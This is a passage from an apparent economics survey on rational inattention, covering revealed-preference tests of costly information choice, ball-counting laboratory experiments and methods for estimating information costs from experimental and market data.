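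When data pass the test, the same reasoning puts limits on the cost of information. The employer with λ = 10 raises her accuracy from 73.1% to 88.1% when her payoffs double. The extra accuracy was worth 1.5 to her before the change and 3 afterwards. An observer who did not know λ could therefore conclude that the extra accuracy costs her between 1.5 and 3, a range that contains the true cost of 2.17.

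Dean (2022), in *Rational Inattention Lecture 5*, gives a formula for two equally likely states and two actions. Let g₁ be the gain from choosing a instead of b in state 1, and g₂ the gain from choosing b instead of a in state 2. If Δ stands for the change from one problem to another, the condition is

ΔP(a|1) × Δg₁ + ΔP(b|2) × Δg₂ ≥ 0.

If both gains rise by the same amount, overall accuracy must not fall, though accuracy in one state may fall if it rises at least as much in the other. With three or more problems, the condition also covers longer exchanges, in which each problem's information is replaced with the next one's, and the last problem's with the first's.

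### Why these conditions cover every separable cost

The experimenter sees only a simplified version of what the person learned. If the employer's test can end in a fail, a narrow pass or an easy pass, and she hires everyone who passes, the records look like those of a pass-or-fail test. The comparison is still valid, because the simplified test yields the same gross payoff as the real one in the problem where it was used and, by Blackwell's theorem, no more than the real one in any other problem. So if swapping the simplified tests between problems would raise the total gross payoff, swapping the real ones would raise it by at least as much, and the person cannot have been choosing optimally.

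The harder half of the proof shows that the two conditions are enough. Caplin and Dean use a result by Koopmans and Beckmann (1957) about assignment problems, such as matching factories to sites. If an assignment yields the highest possible total profit, the factories can be priced so that each site's assigned factory yields at least as much profit, net of its price, as any other factory would there. Caplin and Dean treat decision problems as the sites and information structures as the factories, and the prices become the cost function. Structures the person never uses can be given a prohibitive cost.

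Because costs can be infinite, the conditions cover a fee for a given signal, a choice of precision, a fixed capacity and many kinds of search. They rule out a cost that depends on the stakes. Someone who becomes less accurate under the pressure of a higher reward fails the attention-cycle condition, even if she makes the best use of what she learns.

Particular models of cost carry further restrictions, so it matters which pattern a researcher finds.

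| Pattern in the data | What it counts against |
|---|---|
| Switching actions would raise the payoff | Optimal use of information |
| Exchanging information structures between problems would raise the total gross payoff | Optimal choice of information with a separable cost |
| Accuracy rises when only the size of the reward changes | Fixed information and fixed capacity |
| Exchanging single posteriors between problems would raise the total gross payoff | Posterior-separable costs |
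| Posteriors change with the prior although the person could still reach the old ones | Posterior-separable costs with the same strictly concave measure of uncertainty at every prior |
| The log odds of being right do not rise in proportion to the reward | Mutual information |
| Accuracy differs between states with the same payoffs | Mutual information and other costs that let a modeller merge such states |

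### Counting balls on a screen

*Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention* (Dean and Neligh 2023) tested most of these patterns in the laboratory. The figures for the four experiments below come from an earlier draft of the same title (Dean and Neligh 2018).

Dean and Neligh showed students in New York 100 balls on a screen, some red and some blue. The state was the number of red balls. The students knew the possible numbers and their probabilities, and chose between actions whose payoffs depended on the number. Each student faced the same decision problem 50 to 75 times, with the balls in new positions every time, so Dean and Neligh could estimate how often that student chose each action in each state.

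There was no time limit, and anyone willing to count could find the answer. Participants also had to stay until the whole group had finished, so rushing didn't let them leave early. They made mistakes because they didn't think more care was worth the effort.

In the experiments on added options and rewards, participants earned probability points, each of which raised their chance of winning a fixed prize by one percentage point. Under expected utility theory, people value these points in proportion to their number, which need not be true of dollars. The other two experiments paid $10 in cash for a correct choice.

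Sampling error complicates these tests. For pooled data, Dean and Neligh counted a condition as satisfied only if they could statistically reject a violation. For individuals, they had less data and counted a condition as failed only if the violation was statistically significant. This more lenient standard raises the individual pass rates.

### An added option can make people look

When people choose their information, a new option can make an old one more popular, as the compensation for unsuitable applicants did in the hiring example. Dean and Neligh tested this with 28 participants and two equally likely states, 49 or 51 red balls. Action a always paid 50 points. Action b paid slightly more than a with 51 red balls and less with 49. Some rounds added action c, which paid 100 points with 49 red balls and nothing with 51.

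Without c, a person has little reason to count the balls. If b pays 40 or 52, knowing the state for certain raises her expected payoff only from 50 to 51. When c is available, knowing the state raises it from 50 to 76, so she has more reason to count. If she then finds 51 red balls, she should choose b, which she might never have considered without c.

| Payoff of b with 49 and 51 red balls | Chose b with 51 red balls, without c | Chose b with 51 red balls, with c |
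|---|---|---|
| 40 and 55 | 50.6% | 59.8% |
| 40 and 52 | 21.1% | 63.1% |
| 30 and 55 | 21.4% | 46.6% |
| 30 and 52 | 19.9% | 51.7% |
| All participants | 28.3% | 55.6% |

The overall rise is significant at the 1% level. With only seven people in each group, the results in the separate rows are much less certain, and the rise in the first row is not significant. When there were 49 red balls, people chose b only slightly more often, 6.6% of the time compared with 4.8%. If c had simply made b look better by comparison, people should have chosen b more often in both states.

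Neither random tastes nor fixed information can produce such a rise. The evidence for individuals is weaker, since only 39% of participants showed a significant rise. The experiments in Caplin and Dean's working paper found the same effect, and also that people shifted their attention when it became more important to tell particular states apart.

### Accuracy rises with the reward, but slowly

In Experiment 1.2 of the published paper, 52 people guessed whether there were 49 or 51 red balls. The two numbers were equally likely. A correct guess earned 5, 40, 70 or 95 points towards a $40 prize, and each person made 50 guesses at each reward.

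Accuracy rose from 67% at 5 points to 75% at 95 points. The pooled data satisfy both of Caplin and Dean's conditions. Of the individual subjects, 81% broke neither condition significantly, 17% broke only the attention-cycle condition, and 2% broke only the action-switch condition.

This test is fairly easy to pass, as Dean and Neligh acknowledge. Apart from chance variation, someone who always guesses at random or always counts carefully would pass. With 50 guesses per reward level, a 10-percentage-point fall in accuracy would often go undetected. But accuracy could have fallen as the reward rose, and in the pooled data it did not.

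The Shannon model does much worse. It implies that the log odds of a correct guess equal the reward divided by λ, so

λ = reward / ln(odds of being right).

At 5 points, people were right 66.8% of the time, which is odds of about 2 to 1 and gives a λ of about 7. The same λ should apply at every other reward. Since 95 is 19 times 5, the odds of being right at 95 points should be the odds at 5 points raised to the power of 19, or about 590,000 to 1. But people were wrong about a quarter of the time at 95 points.

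| Reward in points | Observed accuracy | λ that would explain it | Accuracy predicted from the choices at 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.8% | 7.2 | 66.8% |
| 40 | 71.2% | 44 | 99.6% |
| 70 | 72.1% | 74 | 99.99% |
| 95 | 75.3% | 85 | 99.9998% |

In *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning*, Caplin, Martin and colleagues (2026) calculated payoffs from the published data. The observed accuracies in the table follow from those payoffs and agree with the draft.

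### Could a mixture of people explain the slow rise?

Pooling is a serious concern because average accuracy can rise slowly with the reward even if every individual follows the Shannon model. Suppose that 32% of people have a λ so low that they are always right, 46% have a λ so high that they always guess, and the remaining 22% have a λ of 40. Pooled accuracy would be 67% for a reward of 5 points, 71% for 40, 74% for 70 and 75% for 95, each within two percentage points of the observed figure.

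The participants differed a great deal. Some were close to 50% accurate even at 95 points, and others were close to 100% even at 5. The pooled data alone are therefore not enough to reject the Shannon model for individuals.

Dean and Neligh also compared each person's accuracy at pairs of reward levels. In 66 of 221 comparisons, accuracy rose significantly more slowly than the Shannon model predicts, and in 8 it rose significantly faster. Twenty-one participants deviated significantly only in the slower direction, 4 only in the faster direction, 2 in both and 21 in neither. These counts exclude comparisons in which the person was right less than half the time at the lower reward.

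Dean's lecture compares only the lowest and highest rewards, and puts 44% of participants in the too-slow group and 19% in the too-fast group. The two counts differ on how rare fast responses are, but slow ones are more common in both. Ui's estimates from this experiment also supported a weaker response to rewards, even when each person could have a different λ.

Dean and Neligh fitted several models to each person's choices. The Shannon model fitted best for 29% of participants, and it describes them reasonably well. Models with costs that imply a slower response fitted best for 42%, and the other 29% seemed to gather no information at all.

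The slow rise could have other explanations. If some arrangements of balls are easier than others, one person's choices are also a mixture. Dean and Neligh doubt that this matters much, because with 100 randomly placed balls most screens should be about equally hard. People were also more accurate in their first block of questions than later, but leaving out that block did not remove the problem. Between 40 and 70 points, accuracy still rose significantly too slowly for 25 people and too fast for 2.

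The remaining explanation is that people may like being right. Suppose a correct guess brings satisfaction worth 146 points on top of the reward, and λ is 216. The Shannon model then predicts accuracies of 67%, 70%, 73% and 75%, close to the pooled data. Because only one of the 200 questions counted for payment, 146 points is worth only about 29 cents a question. The experiment did not measure this satisfaction, but the calculation shows that rejecting the Shannon model here also depends on assuming that people care only about the prize. Caplin and Dean's conditions are unaffected, because accuracy should still not fall as the prize rises if the same amount is added to every reward.

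### Attention is not simply a fixed capacity

If people had a fixed capacity for information, as in Sims's original model, they would be equally accurate at every reward in this experiment. Caplin, Martin and colleagues turn this idea into a general test. Under a fixed capacity, a person could have learned in any problem what she learned in another, so switching to that information should never raise her payoff.

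The ball-counting data fail this test. When the reward was 5 points, people would have gained about 0.2 points by using what they learned when it was 40. This does not violate the attention-cycle condition, because using what they learned at 5 points would have lost them more than 1.5 points when the reward was 40. The pattern can therefore be explained by a model with a cost of information, but not by one with a fixed limit.

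Caplin and colleagues then applied the test to other experiments.

- In an equation-checking task by Dean and Neligh, 55 people judged whether three or four of seven equations were correct. Accuracy was about 83% at 5 points and 84% at 95, so the test did not reject a fixed capacity. People were already so accurate at the low reward that they had little room to improve.
- In a task about which of two shapes was more common on a screen, accuracy rose from 63% at 1 point to 69% at 16 points. The test rejected a fixed capacity at all four levels of difficulty.
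- In a study by Dewan and Neligh, 81 people counted between 38 and 42 dots, and accuracy rose strongly with the reward. The same people also judged the size of an angle, and there higher rewards made almost no difference.

The same people did both the dot and angle tasks, so differences between people are unlikely to explain the contrast in results. People can recount dots, but looking longer at an angle may not help much. A fixed capacity therefore seems a reasonable assumption for judgements that effort hardly improves, but a poor one for tasks where people can check their answers. Caplin and colleagues also mention a machine-learning system that detects pneumonia in X-rays. When researchers changed the penalties for different errors during training, the system's predictions satisfied Caplin and Dean's two conditions but failed the fixed-capacity test.

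### Changing the prior

To study the effect of prior probabilities, Dean and Neligh had 54 people judge whether there were 47 or 53 red balls, which is easier than telling 49 from 51. The prior probability of one of the two counts (state 1) was 0.5, 0.6, 0.75 or 0.85, and a correct answer always paid $10.

Participants took account of the prior. No one significantly violated the action-switch condition when the prior was 0.5, while 2% did at 0.6, 2% at 0.75, and 11% at 0.85. Violations should have been much more common if people had ignored the prior when they chose.

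At a prior of 0.85, however, the pooled data lie right at the limit. People chose a in 91% of cases when it was correct and 51% when it was not, so they were right about 84.7% of the time. They would have been right 85% of the time if they had always chosen a without looking. Any effort they spent therefore gained them nothing on average, although some individuals may have benefited.

The attention-cycle condition places no restriction on behavior in this experiment, because a general cost function can change with the prior. But the data can test the Shannon model's stricter prediction that posteriors stay the same when the prior changes. Someone who is 70% sure that a is correct when she chooses it at an even prior should be just as sure when she chooses it at a prior of 0.6. At a prior of 0.75, she should always choose a without gathering information.

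Dean and Neligh used each person's choices at the even prior to estimate the belief at which she would stop gathering information, and so to predict whether she would gather any at the other priors. They then compared people whose estimate was significantly below the new prior, who should have stopped, with people whose estimate was significantly above it.

| Prior | Always chose a, among those who should have stopped looking | Always chose a, among those who should have kept looking |
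|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 33% | 3% |
| 0.75 | 46% | 10% |
| 0.85 | 41% | 14% |

The groups differ in the predicted direction at every prior, but the theory predicts 100% in the middle column. Differences in difficulty could explain part of the gap, since someone who would normally not bother to look may still notice the answer on an easy screen.

Among people who should have kept looking, posteriors changed little. Dean and Neligh compared six pairs of posteriors, and only one pair differed significantly even at the 10% level. But the samples were small, with only eight people significantly above the cutoff at 0.85, so not finding differences is weak evidence that there were none.

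### Similar states are harder to tell apart

The last of the four experiments tests whether a modeller can merge states that have the same payoffs. Twenty-three people judged whether a screen showed more than 50 red balls. The number ranged from 47 to 54 in the simplest version and from 41 to 60 in the widest, with every number in the range equally likely. A correct answer paid $10 however close the number was to 50.

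Accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points for each ball further from an even split, a highly significant relationship. The Shannon model, which bases information costs on mutual information, predicts the same accuracy for 51 red balls as for 60. Costs that make similar states harder to distinguish fit best for 73% of participants, while the Shannon model fit best for 17%.

This failure is more decisive than the slow response to rewards. A liking for being right can't explain it, because that would raise accuracy equally in every state. Pooling different people can't explain it either, because each person should be as accurate near 50 as far from it, and so the average should be too. But the result does not count against posterior-separable costs in general, since Hébert and Woodford's neighbourhood cost belongs to that class and allows for similarity between states.

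### Testing posterior-separable costs

Denti (2022), in *Posterior Separable Cost of Information*, gives a test for the whole class of posterior-separable costs. Caplin and Dean's test exchanges complete information structures between problems, and Denti's also exchanges single posteriors, provided that the average belief in each problem stays the same. If the cost is posterior-separable, no such exchange can raise the total gross payoff. *Posterior-Mean Separable Costs of Information Acquisition* (2023) calls this condition *no improving posterior cycles*. It strengthens the condition to characterise costs that depend only on the expected state after learning, such as costs proportional to the fall in variance.

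An example shows why Denti's condition is stricter. Suppose two states are equally likely, and a person chooses correctly 70% of the time in each when the reward for being right is 5. When the reward is 95, she chooses correctly 95% of the time in state 1 but only 50% of the time in state 2. Her overall accuracy rises to 72.5%, so she passes Caplin and Dean's test. But when she chooses a, the action that is right in state 1, she is only 66% sure that it is correct at the higher reward, compared with 70% at the lower one.

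She could replace that belief of 0.66 with a mixture of 0.7 and 0.3, the beliefs she reached at the lower reward, and use the 0.66 in the lower-reward problem instead. Her average belief in each problem would stay the same. She would be right more often where a correct choice earns 95 and less often where it earns 5, so her total expected reward would rise. With an even prior, Denti's condition therefore requires that neither posterior become less extreme as the reward rises.

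The pooled averages from Dean and Neligh's reward experiment do follow this pattern. When people choose a, the revealed probability that it is correct rises from 65% to 69%, 70% and 74% as the reward increases from 5 to 95 points. When they choose b, it rises from 70% to 73%, 75% and 77%. So the slow response to rewards is a problem for mutual information, but these averages are consistent with posterior-separable costs as a class.

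Using experimental data, Denti finds posterior separability a compelling assumption in some situations but not in others. He proposes a more general cost to address some of its shortcomings.

The evidence on priors requires more caution. Denti shows that Dean and Neligh's experiment with different priors cannot reject the assumption that the same measure of uncertainty applies at every prior, because the actions and payoffs never changed. One could always suppose that the cost of every belief exactly offsets its benefit, which would leave people indifferent between all kinds of information. Dean and Neligh's test of the prediction that posteriors stay constant therefore depends on the natural assumption that the measure of uncertainty is strictly curved, which rules out such indifference.

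A better experiment would vary the prior and the stakes together. Denti points out that the theory then makes a rather implausible prediction. If a person learns the state for certain at an even prior, the theory predicts that with slightly higher stakes she will still do so when the prior is almost 1. Most people would surely stop checking when they were already nearly sure. Even before anyone runs the experiment, this is a reason to doubt that one measure of uncertainty applies at every prior.

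### Looking only a little way ahead

State-dependent choice data do not record the order in which people gather information. Gabaix and co-authors (2006) studied that order directly. According to Dean and Neligh, participants faced explicit costs or time limits, and software recorded the order in which they opened pieces of information on a screen. Gabaix and co-authors reported evidence for a rule they call *directed cognition*, in which people are partly short-sighted when they decide what to look at next.

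In the example of safe and risky boxes used to illustrate Weitzman's rule, a fully short-sighted searcher opens the safe box first, because its expected prize net of cost is higher, while someone who looks ahead opens the risky one first. Their expected net payoffs differ by less than 2%, so the order in which they open the boxes distinguishes them much more clearly than their payoffs do.

The best order is known in that example. Dean and Neligh object that the best order is hard to work out in the study by Gabaix and co-authors, which makes it hard to tell whether a short-sighted rule describes people better than full optimisation does. If the evidence holds up, it counts against optimal planning, and no change to the cost function would fix the model. This problem would matter most where one step is useful only in combination with later ones, and least where people can learn all they need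 in a single step.

### Do people know what attention costs them?

Bronchetti, Kessler and colleagues tested whether people correctly value things that make attention easier in *Is Attention Produced Optimally?* (2023). They varied the reward for accuracy and asked participants how much they would pay for an easier task.

The experimenter can run this test without knowing the cost of attention. If the reward for a correct answer rises slightly, a person's expected payoff rises by that amount times her probability of being right. She may also attend more closely, but this adds almost nothing to her net payoff because her attention was already optimal. The value of an aid should therefore rise with the reward at a rate equal to the aid's improvement in accuracy.

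For example, suppose an aid halves λ from 10 to 5 in the Shannon model, and there are two equally likely answers. The aid raises accuracy from 73% to 88% when the reward is 10, a gain of 15 percentage points, and from 88% to 98% when the reward is 20, a gain of 10 points. The person should be willing to pay between 1 and 1.5 more for the aid (1.32, to be exact) when the reward is 20 than when it is 10.

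In all of their experiments, Bronchetti and colleagues found that people would pay more for an easier task when the reward was higher, but the increase was smaller than it would have been if they had judged their attention costs correctly. Experience and feedback did not necessarily remove this bias. People may therefore undervalue reminders, clearer forms and similar aids when the stakes are high. If so, a low willingness to pay for an aid is poor evidence that it would do little good.

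The calculation also relies on a separable cost, so a cost of attention that rises with the stakes could contribute to the result. If misjudgement is the explanation, Caplin and Dean's conditions cannot detect the failure. Someone who believes that concentrating is twice as tiring as it is will learn too little in every problem, but she will satisfy both conditions as long as she acts consistently on that belief.

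## Estimating information costs from data

Choices that pass Caplin and Dean's two tests are consistent with at least one cost of information, and usually with many. To narrow these down, a researcher has to observe how choices change when the reward for being right changes by known amounts.

### Varying the reward one point at a time

Dewan and Neligh (2019), in *Estimating Information Cost Functions in Models of Rational Inattention*, asked 81 people to say whether a screen showed 38, 39, 40, 41 or 42 dots. Each person answered 100 such questions without a time limit, one for each whole number of points from 1 to 100. The points gave the percentage chance of winning $10 or $20 if that question counted for payment and the answer was right. Dewan and Neligh analysed each person separately, in four steps:

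1. *Check that a cost can explain the choices.* Accuracy must not fall as the reward rises, and the number a person names must be the likeliest one given that she named it. For 70 of the 81 people, the data did not reject either condition.
2. *Check that the reward matters.* Accuracy rose significantly with the reward for 42 of these 70. The others' choices reveal little about how their costs rise.
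3. *Look for jumps.* A sudden jump in accuracy at some reward suggests a fixed cost of counting properly, while a gradual rise suggests a cost that increases smoothly.
4. *Compare cost functions.* Each cost function implies a particular curve of accuracy against reward. Dewan and Neligh fitted nine such curves to each person's answers and chose the best, with a penalty for extra parameters.

Of the 42 people who responded to the reward, 19 were best fitted by mutual information, 10 by a fixed cost, 7 by a generalised form of entropy, and 6 by a cost of making normally distributed signals more precise.

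The best-fitting curve of accuracy against reward also gives the size of the cost. Suppose someone is right 30% of the time when the reward is below 60 points and 80% of the time when it is above. At 60 points, the extra accuracy is worth 0.5 × 60 = 30 points, so her fixed cost must be 30 points. If accuracy instead rises smoothly with the reward, she stops where the marginal cost of accuracy equals the reward. Her marginal cost at each level of accuracy is therefore the reward at which she reaches it, and adding up these marginal costs gives the total.

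The third and fourth steps seem to disagree. Dewan and Neligh could not rule out a jump for 29 of the 42 people, yet a smooth curve fitted best for 32. This is probably because their test assumes a jump unless the data reject it, and 100 right-or-wrong answers are often too few to do so. The comparison of curves treats jumps and smooth curves more evenly, so it is the better guide here.

### Reading the cost from a supply curve

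Caplin, Csaba and colleagues (2018), in *Rational Inattention, Competitive Supply, and Psychometrics*, extend this reasoning from guessing tasks to any decision. A competitive firm produces until one more unit would cost as much as it sells for, so economists can read the firm's costs from its supply curve. Here the reward takes the place of the price, and the quality of decisions takes the place of output. The method has four steps:

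1. Multiply all the payoffs in a decision problem by a factor π. An experimenter can do this by paying out with probability π.
2. For each π, calculate the gross payoff and divide it by π. This removes the direct effect of higher pay and leaves the quality of the decisions, Q(π). If a right answer earns π and a wrong one nothing, Q is simply the accuracy.
3. Plot Q against π.
4. Calculate the cost of the information used at π as

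cost = πQ(π) − ∫₀^π Q(t) dt.

The integral is the area under the curve, which equals the net payoff. The cost is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at height Q(π). The formula holds for any information cost that does not depend on the stakes.

With only a few reward levels, a researcher can bound the cost of each increase in accuracy, as in Caplin and Dean's test, and add up the bounds. Suppose a person would be right half the time by guessing, but is right 62.2% of the time when the reward is 5, 73.1% when it is 10 and 88.1% when it is 20.

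| Step in accuracy | Lowest possible cost | Highest possible cost |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 62.2% | 0 | 0.122 × 5 = 0.61 |
| 62.2% to 73.1% | 0.109 × 5 = 0.54 | 0.109 × 10 = 1.09 |
| 73.1% to 88.1% | 0.150 × 10 = 1.50 | 0.150 × 20 = 2.99 |
| Total | 2.04 | 4.69 |

These accuracies come from the Shannon model with λ = 10, where the true cost is 3.28. More reward levels would bring the limits closer together.

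Caplin and colleagues tried the method on 814 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for short tasks. Each screen showed 24 polygons, and the worker had to say whether there were more seven-sided or nine-sided ones. The difference was 1, 2, 3 or 6 shapes, depending on the group. Right answers earned between 0 and 32 points, and each point raised the chance of winning $10 by one percentage point.

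To yield a 20% chance of the prize, a single question with a difference of one shape required a reward of 26.4 points and an accuracy of 76%, and the estimated cost of information was 1.1% of the prize's value. A question with a difference of six shapes required 21.8 points and an accuracy of 92%, and the estimated cost was 0.8%. Across difficulty levels, the estimated costs were closely correlated with the median time spent on each question (0.88), although the method does not use time.

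These costs look small partly because people did well without a reward. In the easiest version, they were right more than 70% of the time even when a correct answer earned nothing. The method assigns no cost to this accuracy, although it took time. The estimates also leave out the 412 people who spent less than five minutes on all 40 questions and did no better than chance. Many of them probably found the task too much trouble, so the results describe only people who were willing to try. When Caplin and colleagues included more of the fast workers, the estimated costs rose.

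### Why market data are harder to interpret

An experimenter knows the right answer to each question, but a shop's records rarely show what customers would have bought with full information. If sales hardly respond to a product's quality, customers may not care about quality, may have been so sure of it beforehand that they didn't check, or may find it hard to judge.

In the hiring example with λ = 10, the employer is 46 percentage points more likely to hire a good applicant than a bad one when her prior is 0.5. With the same tastes and the same λ, the gap is 14 points at a prior of 0.7 and zero at 0.85. An analyst who saw the 14-point gap and wrongly assumed a prior of 0.5 would estimate λ at 36. A group of fully informed employers with varied tastes could produce the same gap with no information cost.

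Costly information weakens people's response to a quality they have to discover, but it often strengthens their response to a payment they can see, as it did with the hiring subsidy.

### Comparing log odds

Kristensen and Zhu (2026), in *Identification of Rational Inattention—Additive Random Utility Models*, split each payoff into a part the person knows beforehand and a part she has to learn. The analyst observes characteristics that affect the known part, the part to be learned, and the cost of information. For a health plan, these might be the premium, the likely medical bills, and the customer's education.

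Their estimate of λ follows from the logit rule. The prior shifts the log odds of an action by the same amount in every state, so it cancels out in a comparison of two states:

λ = difference in payoffs / difference in log odds.

At a prior of 0.7, the odds that the employer hires are 37.7 to 1 for a good applicant and 5.1 to 1 for a bad one. The logarithms of these odds differ by 2, and the payoffs from hiring differ by 20, so λ = 20/2 = 10. At a prior of 0.5, the odds are 2.72 to 1 and 0.37 to 1, and λ is again 10. The analyst doesn't need to know the employer's prior, and the calculation works even if that prior is wrong.

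In a market, the analyst has to estimate the payoffs as well. Kristensen and Zhu show that this is possible, up to a choice of scale, if there are at least three options, including the choice of none, people sometimes choose each option, and some characteristics affect the payoff of only one option. What else the analyst can recover depends on whether people differ in unobserved ways.

| To be estimated | No unobserved differences | Unobserved differences |
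|---|---|---|
| Payoffs that people must learn | Yes, whatever the prior | Yes, whatever the prior |
| Unit cost of information | Yes, whatever the prior | Only if the analyst already knows part of how it varies |
| Payoffs that people know | Yes if the analyst knows the prior, otherwise only with strong assumptions | Only with strong assumptions, including limits on how wrong the prior can be |
| The prior | Yes, once the rest is known | No general result |

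Most real markets are closer to the case in the right-hand column, where the analyst has to assume part of what is being estimated, except for the payoffs that people must learn. The paper is theoretical and includes no estimates from an actual market.

### Using wages and job descriptions

*Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* deals with a harder case, in which the analyst never sees what people learn, such as how well a task suits a worker. It assumes that people's priors are correct and requires two kinds of variation. A visible factor, such as the wage, must change the payoff, and another factor, such as the wording of the job description, must change only the cost of information. That cost must be close to zero for some descriptions.

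The analyst first plots the share of workers who accept a task against the wage and treats the curve as a distribution of *switch points*, the wages at which workers change from refusing to accepting. If information is free, these points are as spread out as the workers' true suitability. If it is costly, workers know less about how the task suits them and respond more alike to the wage, so the switch points move closer together. With payoffs measured in units of the wage,

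λ = (V₀ − V)/(2C).

V₀ is the variance of the switch points when information is free, and V is their variance when information is costly. C is the covariance between the switch points and the log odds of accepting at those wages.

In the hiring example, the subsidy takes the place of the wage, and a charge is a negative subsidy. With a prior of 0.5, a fully informed employer starts to hire bad applicants when the subsidy reaches 10 and stops hiring good ones when the charge exceeds 10. Half of the switch points are therefore at 10 and half at −10, so their variance is 100. If λ is 10, the share hired rises from zero to one as the subsidy goes from −4.34 to 4.34, and the variance is only 7.4. The covariance is 4.63, so the formula gives (100 − 7.4)/(2 × 4.63) = 10.

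The paper applies the model to 137 Mechanical Turk postings from 2017. These form 35 groups of matching tasks that the same client offered at different rewards. The estimated unit cost of information, measured in standard deviations of workers' unobserved suitability, was lowest (0.003) when the description stated both the activity and the amount of work, and highest (0.016) when it stated only the activity. In simulations, making information free raised average acceptance from 2.6% to 12.9%. Doubling the reward then increased acceptance by 2.6%, instead of 22%.

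The data are too limited to support these figures. The 95% interval for the lowest estimated cost runs from 0 to 8, and the intervals for all four types of description include zero. The acceptance rates also depend on an assumed number of workers who saw each posting. The estimated cost was zero for every type of description when a standard formula, the Cardell distribution, replaced the flexible distribution of suitability. The flexible version fitted better, although the difference was not formally tested.

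### When the options themselves are hard to identify

These models assume that people know their options and have to learn only how good each one is. Someone choosing health insurance may be unsure both what each plan covers and what care she will need, and a clearer leaflet helps only with the first.

Engh (2025), in *Rational Inattention to States and Choice Characteristics*, gives each kind of learning its own cost. The choice rule becomes

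P(a|ω) ∝ φ(a)^η P(a)^(1−η) exp(u(a,ω)/λ),

where φ(a) is how often the person comes across option a, and η, between 0 and 1, is the cost of identifying options relative to the cost of learning the state. If η is 0, this is the usual logit rule. If η is 1, the option's overall popularity no longer matters, and people lean towards whatever they come across most.

Suppose one of two plans is always worse by 10, people come across both equally often, and λ is 10. In the usual model, nobody chooses the worse plan. With η = 0.5, 12% choose it, and with η = 1, 27% do, because it takes effort to make sure one has avoided it. Economists have found many people in plans that are clearly worse than another on offer, and the usual model can't explain this if people know what each plan contains.

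An analyst can estimate η when a new product enters the market and people come across two existing products in the same proportion as before. In each state, the log odds of choosing one existing product over the other should then change by 1 − η times the change in the overall log odds. If the overall odds double while the odds among people with diabetes rise by a factor of 1.41, η is 0.5. Other groups of customers should give the same value, which provides a check on the model. The method requires choice shares for each state.

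### Who looks at minority applications

Researchers can sometimes record directly whether people look for information. Bartoš, Bauer and colleagues (2016), in *Attention Discrimination*, emailed fictitious applications to employers and landlords and tracked whether they opened a link to the applicant's CV or personal page. Czech employers opened about 63% of the CVs from applicants with majority names, 47% from those with Vietnamese names and 41% from those with Roma names. Employers in Germany also looked less closely at applicants with minority names. Czech landlords, however, opened minority applicants' pages more often than majority applicants' pages, at about 41% compared with 33%.

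The theory predicts both patterns if employers reject most applicants and landlords accept most. Suppose λ is 10, and an employer's prior is 0.4 for majority applicants and 0.3 for minority applicants. She spends 0.91 on information about each majority applicant and 0.29 on each minority applicant, because she is already fairly sure that she will reject minority applicants. A landlord with priors of 0.7 and 0.6 spends 0.29 on each majority applicant and 0.91 on each minority applicant, because he would accept most majority applicants anyway and has more reason to check the others.

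A general reluctance to read minority applications would not explain the landlords' behavior. However, the clicks do not show whether employers expected less of minority applicants or disliked them, since either would make rejection likely from the start. The clicks also do not provide an estimate of λ.

### Choosing health insurance

Brown and Jeon (2024), in *Endogenous Information and Simplifying Insurance Choice*, estimate a cost of information using choices of prescription drug plans in Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people. People can easily see each plan's premium, but not what they will pay for their own drugs under it. Brown and Jeon can estimate those payments, so, unlike an analyst of job postings, they observe much of what each person has to learn.

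They found evidence that people gather more information when an uninformed choice could cost them more. In their model, offering fewer plans can raise welfare because people choose better and spend less effort comparing plans. Capping out-of-pocket costs also brings larger gains in their model than in standard models.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose two plans have the same premium, but one will cost a person $1,000 more than the other. Either plan is equally likely to be the more expensive one, and her λ is $500. In the Shannon model, she picks the cheaper plan 88% of the time and spends effort worth $164. If a cap reduces the difference to $200, she picks the cheaper plan only 60% of the time, but a mistake now costs her much less, and her effort falls to about $10. A standard model would leave out the $154 of effort she saves.

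Brown and Jeon assume that tastes follow a Cardell distribution, which reduced the estimated information costs to zero in the Mechanical Turk data. This is a reason to check their results with a more flexible distribution, but the two markets are very different, so it doesn't undermine them.

### Where estimates go wrong

Pooling data from people with different λs can make the estimated λ rise with the stakes, as it can in the ball-counting data. If half of a group has a λ of 5 and the other half a λ of 20, and the two states are equally likely, their average accuracy implies a λ of 9.0 when a right answer earns 10 and 17.6 when it earns 100. Only repeated choices by the same people can show whether the estimate rises because of pooling or because the Shannon cost is the wrong model.

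**Assuming correct priors.** Suppose half of all applicants are good, but the employer believes that 70% are. With λ = 10, she hires 97% of the good ones and 84% of the bad ones. An employer with the correct prior who gets a private satisfaction of 3.7 from each hire would make exactly the same choices. An analyst who assumes that priors are correct will mistake her false belief for a taste for hiring, and will wrongly conclude that telling her the true proportion would not change her choices. This mistake does not affect the estimate of λ from log odds, which is still 10. A researcher can distinguish the two explanations by asking people for their beliefs, or by telling them the true proportion and seeing whether their choices change.

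Treating a visible payoff as a hidden one can make the estimate of λ too low. At a prior of 0.5, a visible subsidy of 2 raises the log odds that the employer hires a good applicant from 1.0 to 2.0. If the analyst treats the subsidy as something the employer had to discover, the formula gives a λ of about 2 instead of 10. A sign of this error is that estimates of λ from prices and payments are much lower than estimates from qualities that people have to investigate.

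**Carrying a cost from one task to another.** When Caplin, Martin and colleagues reanalysed Dewan and Neligh's data, they found that higher rewards raised average accuracy at counting dots but made almost no difference when the same people judged angles. A λ estimated from the dot task would therefore have predicted accuracy in the angle task badly. Before relying on an estimate from another task, a researcher can offer two reward levels in the new task and check whether accuracy changes as the estimate predicts. Caplin, Csaba and colleagues suggest that costs may carry over better if researchers break them down into inputs such as time. A cost per minute could then apply to any task where time is the main burden, provided people find a minute of each task about equally tiresome.

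## When several people choose information at once

The employer now shares the decision with a colleague who wants the same outcome. Each of them can run an independent 80% test and tell the other the result. At a prior of 0.5, one test is worth 3 and a second adds nothing, because its result either confirms the first or brings the belief back to 0.5, where hiring and rejecting are equally good. If her colleague runs a test, she has no reason to run one too. At a prior of 0.85, one test is worth nothing, but two fails would lower the belief to 0.26, so the two tests together are worth 0.62. She then has a reason to run a test only if her colleague also runs one.

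Information is a *substitute* if it is worth less to a person when others have it, and a *complement* if it is worth more. Most people who gather information don't share it, but it still affects others because they can infer it from prices or need to guess what its owner will do.

### Prices that give information away

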